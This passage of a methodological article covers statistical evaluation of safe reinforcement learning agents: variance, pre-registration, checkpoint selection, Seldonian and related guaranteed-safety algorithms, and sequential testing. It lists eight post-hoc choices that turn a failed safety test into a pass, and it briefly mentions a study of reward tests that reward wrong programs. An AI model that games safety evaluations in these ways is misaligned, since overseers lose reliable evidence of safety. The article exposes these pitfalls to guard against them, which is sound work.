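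Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested seed pairing in a simulated economy where a government learns its tax policy, with and without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between paired runs were between 0.68 and 0.99 for national output and wealth inequality. In one comparison, the basic income reduced the wealth inequality index by 0.039. The paired interval for this change ran from −0.052 to −0.027, but the interval that ignored the pairing ran from −0.097 to 0.018 and included zero.

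Pairing could reduce the number of runs just as much in the relative test of two robots. With a run variance of 20, a margin of 2 and equal true costs, each agent needs 62 unpaired runs. A correlation of 0.68 between paired runs would reduce this to 20 pairs. But a correlation that high is plausible only if the seed determines something important that both agents share. In Sharma's simulator, the seed apparently determined which of a few economic regimes the government settled into, and the basic income had little effect on this. Two different safe learning algorithms use their random numbers differently, so their runs may have almost nothing in common after the first few updates.

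If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise. If it is zero, pairing leaves the variance unchanged but makes a t test with few runs slightly less precise, although Sharma treats this case as harmless. With five pairs, the test multiplies the standard error by 2.13, compared with 1.86 for two separate groups of five, so the margin of error is 15% larger.

Pairing does not help in a test against a fixed limit, because the limit has no runs to pair with. The remaining options reduce the spread of the method's own results, and most of them change what the study estimates. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* scores each seed by an average over its last few checkpoints. When it scored only the final checkpoint, the results of its less stable methods varied more across seeds. The average is a legitimate quantity to estimate, but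 the engineer installs one policy, and a bad checkpoint at the end of training would barely change the average.

Changing the training can have a larger effect. Verma found that storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision cut the standard deviation between seeds to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. This helps if people will use the low-precision version, but results from it don't support a claim about the original. Verma later retracted an early finding that the two versions performed equally well, because it rested on one seed.

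### What the runs cost

Whether 31 training runs are feasible depends on the task. Reveron-Fonseca trained and re-tested 60 small agents on a laptop in about six and a half hours. For simulated robots, the simulator used to take up much of the computing time. Tomilin and colleagues measured 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second with Safety-Gymnasium and 340,000 to about a million with CRAX on a graphics processor. Because of this speedup, their full evaluation took two weeks instead of nearly a year.

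One PPO run of 500 million steps on Reacher Reach took 13 minutes. At that speed, 31 runs take less than seven hours and 495 runs take about four and a half days. At 20,000 steps per second, they would take nine days and 143 days. A researcher with one such processor can therefore properly test one method on one task, even if the method's cost is quite close to the limit.

Raising the number of seeds in the full CRAX evaluation from ten to 31 would extend it from two weeks to about six. With 495 seeds it would take nearly two years, and even more seeds would be needed if a method had to pass on every task. This is a reason to add seeds only where they are needed. Under the spreads assumed here, a method with a true cost of 20 needs only about seven runs. A lab with little computing power can therefore still demonstrate safety if it accepts some loss of reward and stays well below the limit.

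Faster simulation saves little time for large language models, because most of the time goes into running and updating the model. Physical robots can't run faster than real time. If a test episode takes five minutes, 100 episodes for each of 31 policies take one robot 258 hours, not counting time spent resetting the room or repairing the robot.

Teams in this position can make a narrower claim, about the one policy they have trained. The formula then no longer includes the spread between seeds, and the sample consists of episodes. With σ_w = 20 and a true cost of 23, about 620 episodes, or 52 hours on the robot, give an 80% chance of passing. Verma makes a similar distinction for language models, where one seed can be enough to measure a property of a finished system, such as its speed, if repeated measurements agree closely, but not to show that a training method is stable or improves accuracy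 by 2 points.

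## What should be written down before the results are seen?

A study with enough training runs can still mislead if the researcher decides what to report after seeing the results, and readers usually can't tell. Researchers can make such decisions visible by pre-registering the study, which means depositing their hypotheses, margin, sample size and analysis in a dated record before they see any results. Readers can later compare the paper with that record.

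### Why medicine introduced registration

A trial of a heart drug may record deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. Some will favour the drug by chance, so a researcher who picks the outcome afterwards can often report a benefit from a drug that does nothing. A 1997 US law created a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Each entry gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules and outcomes, including the primary outcome by which the trial will be judged. The registry opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries (Vaccaro, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026). Within a few years, many major journals would publish only trials registered in advance.

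*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

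Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the drop. Later trials did not use tougher comparators, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. A shortage of promising new drugs is also unlikely to explain it, because nearly all the trials tested treatments that other researchers had already studied. But routine heart care had improved, which leaves less room for any treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the drop.

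Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials in their table first received funding before 2000, some as early as 1991, so many had probably begun before the registry existed. Registration could stop those researchers from switching outcomes just before publication, but not earlier.

More persuasive evidence comes from the later trials, where 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate of 57%. This shows that earlier researchers had the opportunity, but not how often they used it. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. The earlier rate also looks high compared with the rate in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, where 33 of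 120 very large trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome.

### Eight ways to turn a fail into a pass

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning have at least as much freedom in their choices as researchers running a drug trial. The invented study of the hazard-zone robot, with run means of 14, 17, 19, 21 and 29, narrowly failed the strict test because its upper bound was 25.4. Each row of the table shows the effect of changing one choice after seeing this result. These effects are also invented, but none is extreme.

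| Choice | Change | Upper bound | Has to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Allow cost in 3% of steps instead of 2.5% | 25.4 | 30 |
| Cost function | Ignore brief contact with the edge of a zone, which removes a tenth of every run's cost | 22.9 | 25 |
| Tasks | Average the result with an easier task on which every run has a cost of 10 | 17.7 | 25 |
| Length of training | Stop earlier, when the worst policy had a cost of 25 and the others were the same | 23.2 | 25 |
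| Number of seeds | Add a sixth run, which has a cost of 20 | 24.2 | 25 |
| Crashed runs | Exclude the run with a cost of 29 as failed training | 21.3 | 25 |
| Summary statistic | Use each policy's median episode, which costs 30% less than its mean | 17.8 | 25 |
| Margin | Tolerate an excess of 0.5 | 25.4 | 25.5 |

The method passes in every row, and a researcher could defend every change in good faith. A limit of 3% is no more arbitrary than one of 2.5%, a robot that grazes the edge of a zone may do no harm, and adding a run looks like extra rigour. But any sixth run with a cost below about 23.8 would have produced a pass, and four of the first five runs were below that. If the sixth run had not produced a pass, the researcher could have tried a seventh.

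Some of these choices have already affected published results. Extending training from 300 to 500 million steps changed seven of 12 verdicts in CRAX, and OmniSafe's plots leave out extreme episodes. With two options for each of the eight choices, there are 256 versions of the same study, and a paper normally reports one. As Vaccaro points out, publishing the code lets others repeat that version but doesn't reveal which other versions the researcher tried first.

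### A registration for the robot

A registration that settles all eight choices fits on one page. The example below assumes that the designers have finished tuning the method and have used ten pilot runs to estimate how much results vary between runs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The method's expected cost per episode, averaged over training runs, is below the limit |
| Method | Code version and all settings as deposited; training target of 22 |
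| Task and cost | Hazard-zone task with default simulator settings; one unit per step inside a zone |
| Limit and margin | d = 25, δ = 0 |
| Training | 500 million steps; only the final policy counts |
| Runs | 21, with no additions |
| Seeds | Calculated by a deposited formula from a public lottery draw one week after registration |
| Test | 1,000 episodes per policy, each with a new random layout and up to 1,000 steps |
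| Crashes | After a hardware fault, restart with the same seed. If training breaks down, test the last policy saved. Exclude no runs |
| Analysis | One-sided 95% t bounds over the 21 run means |
| Verdict | Safe if the upper bound is below 25, unsafe if the lower bound is above 25, otherwise unresolved |
| Also reported | Every run's mean cost, violation rate and reward |
| Earlier work | Ten pilot runs, not included in the analysis; a list of other settings, tasks and limits tried |
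| Deviations | Listed in the paper with reasons, next to the result of the registered analysis |

With the spreads used before and a true cost of 22, the sample-size formula gives 12 runs for an 80% chance of passing. Multiplying by 1.7, in case a pilot of ten runs underestimated the spread, raises the number to 21. If each run takes 13 minutes, as one did on Reacher Reach, the study takes less than five hours on one graphics processor.

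The entry on crashes treats hardware faults and failed training differently. A power cut has nothing to do with the policy's behaviour, so restarting the run is harmless. If training itself fails, testing the last saved policy means the run still counts in the average.

### A template for experiments with AI agents

Vaccaro proposes a registration form for studies that treat language models like the participants in a psychology experiment. Researchers record the exact model version, settings and prompt wording, the rule for discarding unusable answers, and which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to check a finding on several models, they must name all of them and report every result. They may run a study in several stages if they fix the rule for each next step in advance. They sign a statement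 that they have not begun collecting data.

To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three sizes of anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions. On the index used, 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ranged from below 0 to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions to support almost any conclusion. The range probably exaggerates the danger, because it treats each question as a separate study and most researchers would average over all five. Some of the range may also reflect real differences between models.

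Most of the form also applies to trained agents. Researchers record the code version instead of the model version, a rule for crashed runs instead of one for unusable answers, and the tuning history instead of the prompt history. Vaccaro considers standard machine-learning benchmarks less vulnerable than experiments on language models because the benchmarks' tests and measures are fixed. That is only partly true of safe reinforcement learning, where researchers share tasks but still choose the safety limit, the length of training and the number of seeds.

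### Two registered studies from 2026

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six language models still behave safely inside a scaffold, using four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses. A scaffold is software that, for example, splits a question into parts or has a second model criticise the answer. Before collecting data, Gringras recorded the main hypotheses and a margin of 2 percentage points on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. Two of the three scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which is within the margin, and the third lowered it by 7.3 points.

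Because Gringras registered a prediction for each of the four benchmarks, readers can see that only one was confirmed. One failed prediction was that scaffolds would not affect truthfulness, but the share of truthful answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2% with the third scaffold.

The registered plan also helped correct an earlier version of the paper. That version used keywords to detect when a model refused a request, although the plan called for another language model to judge this. When Gringras applied the registered method, four of five exploratory findings turned out to be wrong or overstated. One apparent fall of 28.6 points disappeared, and another of 14.2 points became a rise of 3.6.

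A second part of the study is weaker evidence. Gringras first ran small exploratory tests on three models, with 50 questions per condition, and found that stronger instructions to check for bias could make answers to a bias benchmark less accurate. These tests shaped the hypotheses that Gringras registered for a larger experiment with 300 questions per condition. A registered test on new data is the right way to check an exploratory finding, and the plan called for questions that were not in the main study. But all the questions used were in it. Gringras also did not run the registered statistical tests, and calls the results descriptive.

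| Model | Change in accuracy, exploratory tests | Change in accuracy, larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.0 | −12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −22.0 | −13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | −4.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | −4.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | – | −22.0 |

The three models that Gringras had not explored best support the hypothesis, since accuracy fell in all of them. Among the other three, the change in accuracy reversed direction in one and shrank by nine points in another, so the exploratory figures predicted the size of the effect poorly.

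Zhang's study of leaky reward tests, which used a margin of 1.5 points, goes further in separating the two kinds of evidence. It labels a claim confirmatory if Zhang registered it before the relevant data existed, and exploratory if not. Checks of the measuring tools get a third label. One confirmatory claim is that a check done before training predicts which tasks will reward wrong programs. The correlation was 0.80 in the first family of models and 0.81 and 0.70 in two others. One exploratory finding reversed between families. Models trained with leaky tests did 1.60 points worse on vulnerable tasks in the first family but 1.39 points better in the second. Zhang noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so the claim permanently keeps its exploratory label.

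The paper also reports the plan's failures. Zhang had intended to start only after a manual check confirmed that programs labelled as wrong were in fact wrong. The first check failed because eight of 24 verdicts depended on flaws in the tests, and a replacement failed because evidence overturned six of 20. Zhang then registered a second version of the plan, which called for examining every case instead of samples and required any future check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labels were correct. Zhang also fixed the wording of the conclusion in advance, writing three possible sentences and a rule for choosing between them.

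The share of rewarded errors that were real mistakes fell from 69% to 48% as the rules for excluding doubtful cases became stricter. Each revision could only weaken the paper's claim, so readers have little reason to suspect that Zhang revised the rules to get a better result. But the registrations are in the paper's own code repository, and an independent registry would give stronger proof of their dates.

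### Objections to registration

A safety claim needs a registration only for its final test, once the method is fixed. Vaccaro's form requires only that exploratory work be labelled as such. Most reinforcement learning research is exploratory. Researchers change networks and settings from day to day, and registering every experiment would waste their time, so not every paper should have to register. A paper that introduces a new idea can report costs with their uncertainty and leave the claim of safety to a later study.

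More seriously, a researcher can run the whole study in secret and register it only after seeing the method pass. Vaccaro's form relies on the researcher's honesty, because nobody can check the list of pilot tests or the signed statement. Drawing the seeds after registration works better, because any luck with the secret seeds does not carry over to the new ones. Secret tuning does no harm either, because the new runs test the tuned method. This protection is weaker for language models set to answer as predictably as possible, since repeating the same questions will largely reproduce the secret result.

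Even with new seeds, a researcher can abandon a study that fails and register another. Readers could find the abandoned entry in a public registry, but only if they looked for it and the researcher had registered both studies under the same name. Registered reports reduce the temptation to do this, because a journal reviews the plan before the study begins and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. Machine-learning conferences mostly review finished papers, so they would need a separate track for registered reports.

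Independent reruns are the best check on outright dishonesty. Another group can train the robot with new seeds and see whether the costs agree within their uncertainty. If the software is fully repeatable, the group can also rerun a few of the original seeds and should get exactly the reported costs. This is realistic when the whole study takes five hours, but few groups could afford reruns for large language models or physical robots, so readers of those studies largely have to trust the researchers.

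Researchers also have to change their plans when training fails unexpectedly. Gringras lists nine departures from the plan, four of them later corrected, including a wrong limit on the length of answers. Declaring a change lets readers judge it, but a researcher who has already seen the results can still choose a convenient one. The paper should therefore also report the registered analysis and base its verdict on it. If a bug makes that analysis meaningless, the study becomes exploratory and the researcher has to register a new one with new seeds.

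None of these measures ensures that the registered question is a good one. A researcher can choose an easy task and a generous limit in advance, and the method will pass without any cheating. A registered plan can also contain mistakes. Gringras registered 500 questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and later realised they tested factual knowledge about AI instead.

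## How do selection and repeated checking make an agent look safer than it is?

Pre-registration is simplest when a study tests one policy or method and analyses the data once. In practice, researchers save many versions of a policy and want to use the best one. They also test on several tasks and look at early results to decide whether to continue. These practices are sensible, but they can give an unsafe agent several chances to pass, which raises the overall error rate well above the 5% of a single test.

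### The best of ten checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved at some point during training. Suppose a researcher saves ten checkpoints of the hazard-zone robot and tests each one for 100 episodes. All ten have a true cost of 26, just above the limit of 25. With the spread assumed earlier, each measured mean has a standard error of 2. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost will on average measure about 22.9, which is 3.1 below its true cost.

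An upper confidence bound calculated from the same 100 episodes doesn't correct this, because the formula assumes the researcher tested only one policy. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one checkpoint passes the strict test when every checkpoint has a true cost of exactly 25.

| Checkpoints compared | Average error in the lowest cost | Chance of at least one false pass |
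|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 1.7 units | 14% |
| 10 | 3.1 units | 40% |
| 30 | 4.1 units | 79% |
| 100 | 5.0 units | 99% |

If the checkpoints' true costs differ, selection also tends to pick a checkpoint with a lower true cost. If those costs had a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of ten measurements would be about 4.4 units below the average, with half of that gap due to real improvement and half to luck.

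The remedy is to choose with one set of episodes and report results from another. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses ten-episode tests to choose checkpoints and 1,000 fresh episodes for its published figures. Ten episodes are too few to detect rare violations reliably. In the paper's drone task, a method that penalises violations heavily was safe in 99.9% of episodes, and a policy with that record would complete a ten-episode test without a violation 99% of the time. But a bad choice of checkpoint does not distort the published figures, because luck in the first ten episodes does not carry over to the next 1,000.

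The same rule applies to any other choice made by comparing results, such as choosing settings or the best training run. It even applies to repeated tests of a single policy, because reporting only the best result is also selection. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), which describes an automated system for improving robot policies, one policy succeeded in 53% of episodes in one evaluation and 49% in another, with the same weights and seed.

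### Algorithms with a built-in safety test

Some training algorithms include this separation, so that it doesn't depend on the researcher's discipline. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, called them Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. For a cost limit d, the algorithm has to satisfy

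P(J_C(A(D)) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − α,

where D is the data, A(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, J_C is its expected cost and α is the allowed error rate. A user can impose several such requirements, each with its own error rate.

The algorithm first splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a single candidate policy that should perform well and is likely to pass the safety test. It then uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost, for example with a t interval or Hoeffding's inequality. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found". It must not test a second candidate on the same test data, because this would again give unsafe policies several chances to pass.

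*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, explains why the algorithm must be allowed to return "no solution found". With too little data, no algorithm can show that any policy is safe, and one that has to return a policy can't keep its guarantee. When no solution is found, users can often keep their existing policy, but the approach doesn't work if they have none and must act. An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" also satisfies the guarantee, so we need to know how often an algorithm finds a solution to judge whether it is useful.

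Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated how much insulin a patient should inject before a meal. The safety requirement was a relative test with a margin of zero: a new policy must not increase low blood sugar compared with the existing one. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which puts a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. It could improve on the existing policy after one to five months of a patient's data.

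The guarantee holds only if the confidence bound is valid. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" if they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average is exactly normally distributed. The test data must also represent the conditions in which people will use the policy.

Because the algorithm tests each policy before returning it, the user doesn't need dozens of training runs to establish how the method behaves on average. But the requirement limits the share of attempts that return an unsafe policy, not the share of returned policies that are unsafe. Suppose that 90% of candidates are just above the limit and pass the test 5% of the time, while the other 10% are safe and pass 80% of the time. The algorithm then returns an unsafe policy in only 4.5% of attempts, but 36% of the policies it returns are unsafe. Even with a good test, the user therefore needs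 a training method that usually produces safe candidates.

### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian approach to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to give helpful answers while keeping their average harmfulness below a limit. HC-RLHF has four steps:

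1. People compare pairs of answers and say which is more helpful and which is more harmful. One model learns to predict helpfulness, which serves as the reward. Another learns to predict harmfulness, which serves as the cost. A cost above zero counts as harmful.
2. The algorithm divides the prompts into a set for training and a set for the safety test.
3. It trains the language model to earn a high reward while keeping the mean cost plus K standard deviations at or below the limit.
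4. The trained model answers the test prompts, and the algorithm calculates a t upper bound on its mean cost. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit and "no solution found" if not.

The term with K works as a buffer. Its size is

K = 4 t_B/√B + 2 t_n/√n,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_n come from Student's t distribution. With 4,000 test prompts and a 10% error rate, the second part is only 0.04. The first part would be about 0.65 with a batch of 64 answers, so most of the buffer would come from the noise in training batches. A buffer that grows with the noise does not have the drawback of a margin that does so, because it makes training stricter and leaves the test unchanged.

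In the first of two experiments on the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with a small language model and an allowed error rate of 10%. Each trial used 1,000 examples resampled from the same data. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and a large separate dataset confirmed that they were safe. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the 10% allowed. But because the test never rejected a candidate, the experiment doesn't show that it would catch an unsafe model. The buffer may have been enough to make every candidate safe.

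In the second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues lowered the limit from 0 to −4, −7, −9 and −12 and compared one HC-RLHF model with one Safe RLHF model at each limit. The HC-RLHF models stayed within all five limits, while the Safe RLHF models exceeded the two strictest. Safe RLHF trains towards the limit without a buffer, so some failures are to be expected when the limit is hard to meet. As they acknowledge, one run per limit is too few to show how often either method fails.

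The extra caution did not noticeably reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30, with 15 ties. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, a difference that could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

The guarantee assumes that the test prompts are independent, that their average cost is roughly normal and that users will send the same kinds of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The guarantee also applies to the cost model's scores, so it covers real harm only to the extent that those scores reflect it.

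### Choosing and testing on the same data

Splitting the data is a minor problem in a simulator, where 1,000 fresh episodes may take seconds. It is a bigger problem with data from patients or customers, which are harder to collect, because the part used to choose a policy can't also be used to test it. The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which uses all the data for both choosing and testing but divides the error rate by the number of comparisons, so with thousands of candidates, each one has to pass an extremely strict test.

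*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) avoids both drawbacks by adding random noise to the selection. Its algorithm scores how clearly each candidate policy meets the safety requirements, adds noise to the score and keeps the candidate if the result is above a threshold that is also noisy. It then tests the remaining candidates on the same data with a slightly stricter error rate, and returns the best policy that passes, or the existing policy if none does.

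The noise works because selection is misleading only when it depends on chance features of the sample. With enough noise, replacing any one observation changes the probability of a given short list by at most a factor of e^ε, which was a change of less than 0.1% in the study's main experiment with 12,000 observations. The short list therefore contains little information about those chance features, and the correction for selection is small. With the study's settings, the correction reduced an error rate of 10% to about 8%, which the algorithm then divided among at most ten policies instead of thousands.

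In that experiment, a technology company was deciding which users should receive text messages. A policy had to improve user retention without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. The company had 2,949 candidate policies, and their effects were small compared with the noise. With 12,000 observations and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of simulations. Data splitting and the Bonferroni correction found one in at most 34%.

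The advantage disappears when the effects are large. On artificial data with 2,500 candidates and clearer differences, SNPL found an acceptable policy 20% of the time, compared with 51% for the best way of splitting the data and 54% for Bonferroni.

In the same study, Cho and colleagues used 75% of at most 500 observations to choose a policy and tested it on the remaining 125 or fewer with a normal approximation. Up to 44% of the policies that passed were unsafe, although the allowed error rate was 10%. They attribute the excess to the approximation, but it may also reflect the difference between how often an algorithm returns an unsafe policy and the share of returned policies that are unsafe.

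SNPL's guarantee assumes a fixed list of candidates and independent observations from a randomised experiment with known probabilities. It also assumes that one decision doesn't affect the situation in which the next is made. This last assumption is plausible for text messages to different users but false for a robot, because each move changes its position. For the robot, testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes is simpler and takes fewer resources.

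### Changing a policy that has already passed

Testing a policy can be dangerous, because an unsafe one could injure someone. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) shows how to bound a new policy's violation probability before anyone runs it, using episodes of an older policy known to be fairly safe.

Suppose that, in every state, the new policy is at most r times as likely as the old one to take any given action. The probability of a particular course of events over T steps includes T action probabilities multiplied together, so it can be at most r^T times as high under the new policy. This is true of every course of events that ends in a violation, and adding them up gives

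ε_new ≤ ε_old · r^T,

where ε_old and ε_new are upper bounds on the violation probabilities of the two policies. SPoRt enforces the ratio by adjusting the new policy's action probabilities at every step.

Cloete and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. About 10,000 episodes of the old policy gave an upper bound of 0.9% on its violation probability, at 99.99999% confidence. With r = 1.12, the bound for the new policy was 10%, and the robot reached the goal about 2% faster. With r = 1.25, the bound was too close to 100% to be useful.

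The real risk was much smaller. Cloete and colleagues ran each new policy for 1,000 episodes, and the upper bounds from these tests stayed at about 2.5% over the same range of r. One version of the method, which enforces the ratio while training the new policy, still had a bound of about 2.5% at r = 100.

The exponent T makes the method impractical for long episodes. If the hazard-zone robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, r can be at most 1.0007 before the bound doubles, which leaves the new policy almost no room to improve. The guarantee also requires policies that choose actions at random, and an environment and starting conditions that stay the same. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim but uses data from the safe policy to calibrate how far a new policy may depart from it, with a guarantee that holds for finite samples.

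If testing the new policy is harmless, a direct test gives a much tighter bound. SPoRt is worth considering when the first few episodes would put people or equipment at risk.

### Safe on all eight tasks, or on some of them

A study with several tasks needs a correction for multiple tests only for some claims. Suppose a researcher will call a method safe only if it passes the strict test on all eight CRAX tasks. If the method is unsafe on any task, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the test on that task, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all eight. Each test can therefore use the ordinary 5% error rate.

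Requiring a method to pass on every task lowers the power. If a method is safe on all eight tasks and each test has 80% power, it passes all of them only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), assuming the tests are independent. For an 80% chance of passing all eight, each test needs about 97% power. With the spreads used earlier and a true cost of 23, that takes 64 training runs per task instead of 31.

A claim about only the tasks a method passed needs a correction for multiple testing. If the true cost is exactly at the limit on all eight tasks, the chance of at least one false pass is 34%. A researcher who then reports that the method is "safe on Point Goal" has selected that task by its result, just as others select a checkpoint. Summaries such as "safe on six of eight tasks" need the same correction.

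The Bonferroni correction would test each task at 0.625%, so that the chance of any false pass is at most 5%. If the true cost is 23, reaching 80% power then takes about 56 runs per task. Holm's method gives the same protection with slightly more power. It tests the task with the strongest evidence first, at the strictest error rate, then relaxes the rate after each pass and stops when a task fails. If only one task matters to the user, naming it in advance makes the correction unnecessary.

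### Safe and no worse in reward

Researchers often want to claim that a new method is within the cost limit and earns at least as much reward as an existing one. This requires a strict test of the cost and a non-inferiority test of the reward with its own margin. Because both tests must pass, neither needs a correction for multiple testing. If each has 80% power and they are independent, the chance of passing both is 64%.

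The actual chance may be lower for the hazard-zone robot. A policy that takes short cuts through the hazards tends to have both a higher reward and a higher cost, so runs that make the reward test easier to pass make the cost test harder to pass. In the worst case, the chance of passing both would be 60%. Each test needs 90% power to guarantee an 80% chance of passing both, however their results are related.

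The claim changes if the researcher tests ten methods and reports the one with the highest reward among those that passed the cost test. Unsafe methods often have higher rewards, so this choice favours any unsafe method that passed by luck. Researchers must either correct the cost tests to account for all ten methods or test the winner again with new training runs. SNPL can handle the cost and reward requirements together if users add reward to the list of outcomes that must not get worse, as Cho and colleagues did with user retention.

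### Looking at the results early

Checking a study before it is finished also gives an unsafe agent extra chances to pass. If researchers check a two-sided 5% test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant result, they get a false positive about 14% of the time. For the one-sided test of a cost limit, the false positive rate is about 13%. With enough checks, an agent exactly at the limit is certain to pass eventually. In the last section's invented study, testing again after adding a sixth run was an unplanned second check.

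*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* measured the effect of repeated checking in a system that automatically replaces a robot's policy when a new one seems better. In simulations with a check after every 100 episodes, up to 1,200, an ordinary test wrongly replaced the policy 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate.

Clinical trials have long handled this problem with group-sequential limits. Researchers plan the number of checks and require stronger evidence at each one, so that the total chance of a false positive stays at 5%. The table uses the example of the physical robot that needed about 620 test episodes, or 52 hours, when its policy had a true cost of 23. It shows how many standard errors below the limit the average must be at each of five checks. The last two columns are standard schemes named after the statisticians who proposed them.

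| Episodes so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 3.92 |
| 250 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 2.77 |
| 375 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 2.26 |
| 500 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 1.96 |
| 625 | 1.64 | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| **Total chance of a false pass** | **13%** | **5%** | **5%** |

If the policy's true cost is 20 instead of 23, it has about a 75% chance of passing at the first check, after ten hours, under Pocock's scheme. Under the O'Brien–Fleming scheme, the chance of passing by the second check, after 21 hours, is about 88%. The O'Brien–Fleming scheme is better for a policy closer to the limit, because its final requirement is only slightly stricter than an ordinary test's. To keep the same power as a study with a single analysis, it needs a few per cent more episodes, while Pocock's needs over a fifth more.

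If an agent looks dangerous, researchers can stop the test at any time without a statistical correction, as long as they then count the study as not having shown safety. Stopping for this reason can't make an unsafe agent pass. But retraining the agent and testing it again until one version passes amounts to choosing the best of several checkpoints.

### Confidence sequences

Group-sequential limits require a schedule of checks, but other methods let researchers check after every episode and stop whenever they like. These methods can be understood as a series of bets against the claim that the agent is unsafe.

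Suppose a policy is allowed to exceed the cost limit in fewer than 5% of episodes. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each episode, multiplying the money by 0.99/0.95 if the episode stays within the limit and by 0.01/0.05 if it doesn't. If the true violation rate is 5%, the tester breaks even on average, because 0.95 × 0.99/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.01/0.05 = 1. At higher rates, the tester loses money on average. By Ville's inequality, if the true rate is 5% or higher, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. The tester can therefore stop as soon as the money reaches 20 units and declare that the violation rate is below 5%.

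This takes 73 episodes without a violation, compared with 59 for the exact test with a fixed sample. In return, the tester can continue after one violation, but needs about 39 more clean episodes. A researcher who had planned 59 episodes would have failed the test and could not simply add more.

The same idea gives a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) defines it by the condition

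P(L_t ≤ θ ≤ U_t for all t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where θ is the true value and L_t and U_t are the ends of the interval after t observations. An ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size fixed in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, all the intervals contain the true value at once in at least 95% of studies, so the researcher can stop at whichever one seems convincing.

This requires wider intervals. For normally distributed data with a known spread, a common confidence sequence extends at least 3.0 standard errors to either side of the average, instead of 1.96. Matching the width of an ordinary interval therefore takes about 2.4 times as much data. However, a study of a clearly safe agent can stop early. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* simulated two tests that allow checking at any time, which wrongly replaced the policy in 0.3% and 0.7% of cases. The first detected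 a real improvement of 8 percentage points 61% of the time, after an average of 920 episodes, and the second detected it 86% of the time, after an average of 700.

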